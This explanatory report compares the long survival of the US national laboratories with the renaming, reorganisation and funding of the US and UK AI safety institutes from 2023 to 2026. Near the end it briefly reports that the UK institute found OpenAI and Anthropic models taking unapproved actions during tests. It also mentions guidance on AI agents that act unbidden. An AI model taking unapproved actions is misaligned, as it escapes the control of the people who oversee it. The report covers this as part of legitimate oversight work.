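# How government technical institutions survive changes of administration: the US national laboratories and the AI safety institutes

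## The national laboratories, the AI institutes and what counts as survival

Governments fund technical work that few outsiders can judge, such as maintaining nuclear weapons, running particle accelerators and testing artificial intelligence systems. The bodies that do this work answer to elected leaders, and a new president or prime minister may close a body that a predecessor founded, rename it, cut its funding or leave it alone. The oldest US national laboratories have survived fourteen changes of president. The American and British governments each founded an institute to test AI in 2023, and within three years both had renamed and reorganised theirs. People dispute why the older bodies lasted and whether a young testing body could have the same protection.

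### The laboratories and their owners

In American usage, a national laboratory is one of the Department of Energy's 17 research laboratories. The laboratories' research ranges from weapons and reactors to fusion, materials and renewable energy. Some are small. Ames Laboratory in Iowa, founded in 1947, has 450 employees, according to the National Laboratories' *Our Labs*.

The federal government owns the laboratories but runs only one of them, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, whose staff work mainly on fossil fuels and carbon management, as the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* explains. Contractors run the other 16. In 2020, according to the council of the laboratories' directors (NLDC 2021), Princeton University ran the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, the non-profit Battelle Memorial Institute ran Pacific Northwest, and a limited liability company called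 Triad National Security ran Los Alamos. American officials call such a contractor-run laboratory a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes as a special type of government-owned, contractor-operated centre that supports a federal agency's mission.

As a result, most of the people who do the department's work are not civil servants. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) counts about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, though the second figure also includes workers at weapons plants and clean-up sites. Federal offices supervise the contractors. The Office of Science oversees 10 of the 17 laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), and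 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, oversees three. Congress provides most of the laboratories' money through the department. Other federal departments, universities and companies also use the laboratories.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Department of Energy

The laboratory system is older than the Department of Energy, which owns it. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to design and build the first atomic bomb. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to a short history by the department. Congress then debated whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to civilians and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the wartime sites, including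 Los Alamos. The Commission's charter continued and widened the research. Its purposes included basic nuclear science, energy production and the medical use of nuclear materials, according to a department account of those years. The government also continued its wartime practice of hiring universities and companies to run the sites.

Congress has since abolished the laboratories' parent agency twice. By the 1970s, critics objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry, and an energy crisis had created demand for a coherent national energy policy. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. It split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the weapons programme and research. The Department of Energy dates the opening of both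 to January 19, 1975. According to the department's *DOE Marks 40 Year Anniversary, LM Marks 14 Years*, the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 abolished ERDA. The new department opened on October 1 of that year, two years and eight months after ERDA had.

So the laboratories have outlasted two of the agencies that owned them, as well as many presidencies. Both agencies had a statutory basis, meaning that an act of the legislature established them and set their duties, and Congress abolished each with another act that transferred the laboratories to a successor. Any explanation of why the laboratories lasted has to account for why the agencies above them did not, even though the two shared a field, a budget process and most of their supporters in Congress.

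### The two AI institutes

The US institute belongs to the Commerce Department. It was set up in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its scientists examine unreleased models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They look, for example, for ways a model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The British institute also opened in 2023 as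 the AI Safety Institute, and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute has been through one change of president, and the UK institute through two changes of prime minister.

### Who may reorganise a government

In the United States, Congress mainly determines the structure of the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* names three tools it uses to do so: authorizing laws, appropriations laws and oversight. An authorization permits a programme to exist and may cap its spending, while an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized $67 billion for scientific research and development but, as the Department of Energy notes, did not appropriate it, so a laboratory director could not have used the authorization to hire anyone. The department could, however,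 spend the $8.24 billion that Congress appropriated for its science programmes for fiscal year 2024. A public body in the American system therefore needs both permission and money, and has to secure the money again every year.

A president needs Congress's agreement to reorganise agencies that Congress created. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) describes a shortcut that presidents had for about half a century. From 1932, with gaps, Congress let the president submit a reorganisation plan that, under most versions of the law, would take effect unless one or both houses voted it down, so the plan's opponents had to find the votes to stop it. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans, including the one that created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in a case about another statute, that Congress could not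 veto executive action in this way without passing a law. Congress changed the procedure in 1984 to require the approval of both houses and the president's signature, but the authority expired that year and no president ever used the new version. Two bills introduced in February 2025 would revive the authority, but Congress had passed neither by December 2025.

A president may, however, reorganise or abolish offices he sets up himself as he likes, so long as he does not directly violate a statute, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The President’s Reorganization Authority*. An administration created the US AI safety institute, so a later administration could rename it and change its emphasis without a vote in Congress.

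A British prime minister can reorganize government departments more freely than an American president can. The Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* finds that prime ministers face few limits on creating and abolishing departments and don't have to ask Parliament first. They usually have to lay an order before Parliament to transfer the legal functions, but the order generally stands unless members of Parliament object. American presidents had a similar default before 1983. Prime ministers use the power often. Theresa May created three departments in 2016, and her successors had abolished or restructured all three by February 2023. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, has kept much the same functions since 1964. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (White and Dunleavy, 2010) defends the power as a useful way to meet new problems and to show voters what a government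 cares about.

Andy Burnham became prime minister on July 20, 2026, and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the three-year-old department that housed the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published by July 22, moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The institute continued to operate, and its directors wrote to Burnham at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), although its website still placed it in the dissolved department. The US national laboratories went through much the same thing in 1975 and 1977, when their parent agencies were abolished and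 they passed to successors. Those transfers required acts of Congress, whereas the British one required only a decision by a prime minister in his first days in office.

### Three things that can survive

An institution can survive a change of government in three senses. Its legal body may still exist, with a place in a department and a line in a budget. It may also keep its name and remit, so that its staff still work on the problems the founders hired them to work on. Or it may keep its working capacity, meaning enough staff and money, settled leadership, and the freedom to publish its findings. A government can change the name and remit or weaken the working capacity without abolishing the legal body, and it will usually find that easier than closing the institution.

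In November 2026, the US institute still existed, but it was on its third name in three years and had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. The institute had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Burke that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about this. Some people also told Burke that closeness to the president could bring the institute more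 standing and perhaps more money. But the empty director's post and the halt to publication are hard to read as anything other than lost capacity, which a count of surviving agencies would miss.

The same test applies to the laboratories, since it would be unfair to judge them by whether they exist and the AI institutes by whether they flourish. The laboratories have continued to exist legally under every president since Truman, but their names and remits have been less steady. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, for example, is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, put energy first in the late 1970s, weapons in the 1980s, and the clean-up of old weapons sites and the care of the existing stockpile after the Cold War. If survival means legal existence, all the laboratories and AI institutes have survived so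 far.

### A sample made of survivors

The comparison has a serious weakness, survivorship bias, which more detail about the laboratories can't remove. The laboratories are about eighty years old and the institutes are three years old. Anyone who studies the laboratories to learn how institutions last has picked them because they lasted. A trait that all the survivors share, such as having a contractor or a friendly senator, may have been just as common among institutions that closed.

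A hypothetical example shows how much survival can be due to luck. Suppose that a government founds 100 technical bodies, that each surviving body has a 2 per cent risk of abolition every year, and that nothing about a body's design affects this risk. After eighty years about 20 will remain (0.98 to the power of 80 is roughly 0.20), and it would be easy to find something admirable that they have in common. The AI institutes present the opposite difficulty, because three years of survival is weak evidence of whether an institution is safe or precarious. A body with a 2 per cent annual risk has a 94 per cent chance of lasting three years, and one with a 10 per cent risk still has a 73 per cent chance.

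The 17 laboratories share an owner and, for the most part, a source of money, so whatever protected one probably protected several, and they should not be counted as 17 separate pieces of evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration are somewhat useful comparisons because they worked in the same field and did not survive. They already make it doubtful that a statute is enough to keep an agency alive. Large samples that include agencies that were abolished would provide better evidence. Also, what protects a system with a budget in the billions may do nothing for an office that gets $10 million.

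### Six views

People explain the laboratories' survival in five ways. Some credit acts of Congress and yearly appropriations, which a president cannot lawfully undo alone. Others point to the jobs that a laboratory brings to its district, and to the senators and representatives who defend them. A third explanation is the operating contracts, which place a university or a company between the scientists and the government of the day. Nuclear weapons may explain most of it, since a country that keeps an arsenal needs someone to look after it. A less flattering explanation is that the laboratories last because they take up whatever work each new government wants done. Still others object to the aim of survival itself. They argue that public technical bodies should not be hard to close, because voters who change their government are entitled to change what it pays for.

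## The US AI Safety Institute from 2023 to 2026

### Founding without a statute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023, according to CounselStack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The next month, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at his direction, as Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute had no statutory basis and relied on AI companies' consent. Leading AI developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines for testing and transparency reports, according to ABC News.

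President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, according to Voxlogue's *Trump signs AI executive order creating frontier model framework and cybersecurity clearinghouse*, but the institute stayed open. Congress has separately authorized its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to work on AI standards, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes, so the staff still had lawful work to do. That authorization doesn't protect a particular unit, though. NIST could do the same work in another office, under another name or with fewer people. The institute continued to exist legally after the change of president because the new administration chose to keep it.

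### The new remit of June 2025

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) five months after the revocation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. In the statement that Mitchell quotes, he promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI and ensure the systems met national security standards.

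Under Biden, the companies working with the institute agreed to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development". Of these three aims, Lutnick's statement included only security, which he tied to national security. The new name drops "safety" and adds "innovation", but the institute continued to test models.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House gave CAISI more specific instructions than the secretary had. The center was to study the leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) mentions both. The center had a narrower remit than its founders gave it, but more than fifteen months after the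 change of president it could still test models and publish the results.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him almost immediately. Mitchell reports that Burns was still onboarding. That could be consistent with the account of Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, who wrote in a letter that the administration had ousted Burns four days into his tenure (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

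The reason is also uncertain. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Khanna, citing press reports, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk". The timing makes this explanation plausible, but the department did not confirm it.

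Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. That office oversees most of the national laboratories. Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios on July 20 and named Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, as acting head of CAISI. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Khanna, again relying on press reports, wrote in his letter that the White House had forced Fall out.

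The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. Almost four months later the post was still empty and others had also left the center, according to ABC News. Someone who runs all of NIST can sign CAISI's papers, but has less time than a dedicated director would to recruit its staff or argue its case to the rest of the government.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, while Fall was still director, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the lead in work close to CAISI's own. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns AI models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. It gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring this ability. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure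 Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

The director of the NSA designates models that score above a threshold as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

The three lead bodies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design all this. The order does not name CAISI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed text with a draft from May and finds that only the signed version includes the Commerce Secretary among those to be consulted. The draft would have allowed the government 90 days of access.

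The order covers cyber capabilities, while CAISI also works on chemical and biological risks. It did not abolish anything CAISI had, but it put the most sensitive testing into a classified process under other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

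### What CAISI stopped publishing

In the same June 9 story, the Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Asked about the instruction, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

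The pause was not complete. In July, the month after the reported instruction, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by CAISI and the UK institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained more narrowly in that letter that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study.

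The center also continued to publish general guidance. On October 16 the center, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents do things nobody told them to do during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws partly on the center's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. This suggests that the technical staff were still at work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies are asked to report such incidents voluntarily to the center and the NSA. On November 24 the center released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. "Uplift" is the extra help a person gets from an AI system, compared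 with working without one.

The Associated Press's statement in early November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The center still published guidance on how to test models and handle incidents, but it had largely stopped telling the public how particular models performed. Buyers, journalists and members of Congress would want that information most from a public testing body, but it is also the information most likely to embarrass a company or help an attacker. The administration may therefore have had a security reason for the pause as well as a political one.

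### The response in Congress

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on June 26. He supported the aims of the executive order and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that public findings help researchers everywhere, and that CAISI had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products with its reports on DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to publish.

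The order's wording gave him another reason to worry. It says the three lead bodies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The Office of Senator Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides what to share, which would let an intelligence agency control what outside researchers learn from the tests. The sentence can also be read to mean that the director decides only whether a model counts as a covered model.

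Khanna wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask why the White House had reportedly removed two directors, blocked CAISI's reports and taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and he requested answers by September 1. In early June, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger center.

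A letter from a senator or from the minority party's senior member on a committee cannot force a department to answer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so they will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. The incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate many technology subjects, including AI companies and the White House's ties to industry.

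Support for government testing does not always extend to this center, though. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10 would require reviews of powerful models before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to hand their models to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argued that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

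### "Super intelligence" and the third name

On September 29 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He had complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as the law already defines "artificial intelligence", so the order changed no agency's legal powers.

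The order applies to websites, reports, letters and other "non-statutory documents". A president cannot rewrite a statute, so the order required Kratsios to propose a new legal definition within 60 days for Congress to consider. The institute's name was not in any statute, so this limit did not protect it.

By the next day, NIST had retitled its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The renaming of 2025 had signalled a different purpose, but this one mostly followed a rule for the whole government. NASA was also planning to change organisational titles, on a schedule that ran into December, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" would have been enough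 to comply, but the center's new name also puts innovation ahead of standards.

### The White House moves closer

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None comes from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, including on standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

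Reports of the plans for CAISSI itself rely on unnamed sources. A White House official told The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on October 12. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The Associated Press's two former officials described an informal reporting line in November, which is consistent with this account but does not confirm that anyone had moved.

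There is a reasonable case for the move. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA director to consult certain officials, including Cairncross and Kratsios but not the Commerce Secretary, before deciding which models are dangerous enough to count as covered. Testers who report to Cairncross and Kratsios would be closer to that decision than testers who stay in the Commerce Department. The White House official gave The Information much the same reason, saying that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer. Supporters also hope the move would help the center get more than its $10 million a year.

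The objection to this reporting line is that the officials the center advises can also give it instructions. The Journal reports that Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* fear that officials could change or play down its findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues there that the administration treats model safety as a national security issue in order to keep its decisions secret, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Closeness to the White House could well give the center more influence over what the government does while letting the public see less of its work. Which effect matters more depends on whether one thinks the center exists mainly to advise officials or to inform the public.

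### Disruption within one administration

The change of president in January 2025 led to a revoked order, a new name and a narrower remit. Nearly everything else happened more than a year later, under the same president. The events of 2026 don't fit that well with the idea of a new government slowly taking apart what it had inherited. The administration had itself chosen both Burns and Fall. Its own Action Plan created the duty to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and officials in the same White House reportedly ordered the pause less than a year later.

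A more likely explanation is that the center's subject became important. The Journal's sources linked the June instruction to fears that new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. While AI testing seemed a minor technical matter, few senior officials had a reason to interfere with a small office in the Commerce Department. Once it became a national security matter, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the White House all wanted a role. If that is right, a rule protecting the center only when a new president took office would not have prevented most of its trouble.

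One center under one administration is too little evidence to tell whether the cause was the technology or this president's way of governing. The UK institute is the closest comparison, since it dealt with the same technology in the same years under different governments.

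## The UK AI Safety Institute from 2023 to 2026

### From Sunak to Starmer

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the same year Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team set up by the government earlier that year. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was only a few months old. The government gave it £100 million to evaluate the risks of new models, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like its American counterpart, it had no statutory basis and could test unreleased models only with the companies' agreement.

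After Labour won the general election of July 2024, the new ministers promised to make the institute permanent, although they could have closed it without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told Parliament on July 26, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that a planned law on the most powerful AI models would also put the institute on a "statutory footing" and give it a permanent remit. Codification, which means giving a statutory basis to a body that the executive created on its own authority, would have given the institute more protection than it had under the Conservatives, who created it.

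### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government said in DSIT's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

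Kyle denied that the institute's work was changing. Ten days later he told Parliament, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better described what the staff had always done, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination. If that is right, the institute lost little. But the criminal misuse team was new, and ministers had now publicly excluded a subject, which makes it harder for staff to take it up later. The change was a mild re-scoping, in which an institution stays open but changes what it works on.

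Kyle's stated reason was that Britain could not get the economic benefits of AI without dealing with the risks, and that national security was central to the government's programme. He also used "security" to include danger that might come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them, and cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in support. Unlike Howard Lutnick, who renamed the American institute four months later, Kyle did not complain about the institute's earlier work.

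### What became of the promised law

Later in 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the planned bill would make the institute an arm's-length body independent of DSIT, Tech Monitor reported. Ministers fund such a body but do not run it from day to day. The government also repeated the promise of a statutory footing in its reply to a Commons committee, which Radmore summarises in *Government responds on governance of AI*.

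The bill did not appear. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark replied, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. She did not mention the institute. That September, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* still called for a statutory footing and reminded Kyle that he had once agreed. On July 16, 2026, four days before Starmer left office, a minister asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth" and to the institute's good work, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026, Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement under Burnham either.

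By October 2026 the institute's most likely route into law was a different bill, on cyber security, which the Lords were considering. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. One of them would name the institute in the bill, according to the text UK Parliament published. On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with later regulations to supply the detail, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause from the same month that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world.

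Giving the government a power to test models would not guarantee that this institute does the testing, because a later prime minister could assign the work to another body. Parliament was still considering the bill in late October, so 27 months after Kyle's promise the institute continued to depend on ministers' decisions, although it had grown considerably in that time.

### Three governments' money

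In 2025 Starmer's government allotted the institute £240 million, and its annual budget was about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. In May 2026 a New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the institute's total backing at £360 million. The institute then had about 100 employees, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

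The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Burnham's government added £120 million in October 2026. That is nearly twice the institute's annual budget, although the government may spread it over several years. Three prime ministers from two parties have now funded the institute, which is better evidence of cross-party support than their statements about it.

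### The end of DSIT

The Financial Times reported on July 17, 2026, three days before Burnham took office, that he planned to abolish DSIT. Matt Clifford, who had advised Starmer on AI, wrote on X that this would be "a big mistake". He argued that a reorganisation would tie up the most senior science and technology officials at a critical moment. The trade association techUK said work would slow down at bodies including the institute, according to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*.

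Burnham went ahead with the reorganisation. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur. This matters more for the institute than for most public bodies because its technical staff could work for the companies whose models they test. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had turned down a technology job in San Francisco to work at the institute.

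The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected to the whole design. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that Burnham had broken up the department just as it was recovering from the disruption of its creation. Science went to the business department, digital services went to the culture department, and AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now had to work across two departments, neither of which ran the government's digital service. The think tank had earlier estimated in *Creating and dismantling government departments* that a new department costs at least £15 million directly, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity.

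The government replied in the Cabinet Office's fact sheet that technology is the foundation of all industry and not a separate sector, so its functions belong in the departments where they can do the most good. That is a reasonable argument for moving science policy next to business policy, but it does not explain why the institute went to the centre of government. Burnham argued that a new AI Taskforce serving the prime minister should direct AI strategy. Some people outside government also thought that critics were exaggerating. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, on DSIT's low morale and "perpetual restructuring", while Coe doubted that redrawing departments would do as much damage as people predicted.

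Most of these objections concern DSIT as a whole. The institute moved intact to a more powerful department, and Hogarth's warning applies to it most directly. So far there is little sign of an exodus. In October Narayan said, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts. That figure is too rough to rule out the loss of ten or twenty people, but it does rule out a collapse. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time post at the end of September. She cited personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

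### Borrowed models

In the weeks after the move, the institute's most serious problem came from Washington. In April 2026 it had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the institute did not get access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

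Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was also one of the officials who reportedly told the American institute to pause its public reports. A senior US official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

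On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. It is uncertain how much access the institute lost and regained. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, and Narayan did not list all the models, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

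A British statute could not have prevented this. The law that Kyle promised in 2024 would have protected the institute's existence and remit, but the White House had threatened neither. Parliament could go further and require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. A company under pressure from Washington might then delay its British launch, and the institute would still lack access to a model that Americans were already using. Even a power to inspect companies anywhere in the world would be hard to use against a company whose own government objected. Such laws would give British ministers some leverage, because AI companies want British customers, but ministers would still have to negotiate for access.

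### The British and American records

Both institutes still exist as legal bodies, but not because of a statute. In the first half of 2025, the UK and US governments both dropped "safety" from their institute's name and placed more emphasis on national security. Only the US government has changed the name again since.

The British institute and its US counterpart differ in working capacity. In late 2026 the British institute had a director and a growing budget, and it still published findings on particular models, which its US counterpart had largely stopped doing. In August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during tests. In November it warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham asked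 the institute to publish the letter (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*), so its publication is weak evidence that the institute could publish something he disliked.

Funding explains part of the gap between the British and American institutes. The American budget was about an eighth of the British one, too small to pay for the British institute's staff and computing. But a larger budget does not make it harder for officials to tell an institute to stop publishing, and the British funding may itself be a result of political support.

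Ministerial support looks more important. Narayan was the junior minister for AI under Starmer, and Burnham promoted him, so the institute kept an advocate who knew its work. The prime minister's own interest mattered less at first. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham in July. His reorganisation still left the institute intact. The British record also complicates the idea that the US institute got into trouble because its subject had become important. AI testing became a national security matter in Britain in the same months, and Burnham too brought the testers closer to his office, but he gave them more money and they kept publishing.

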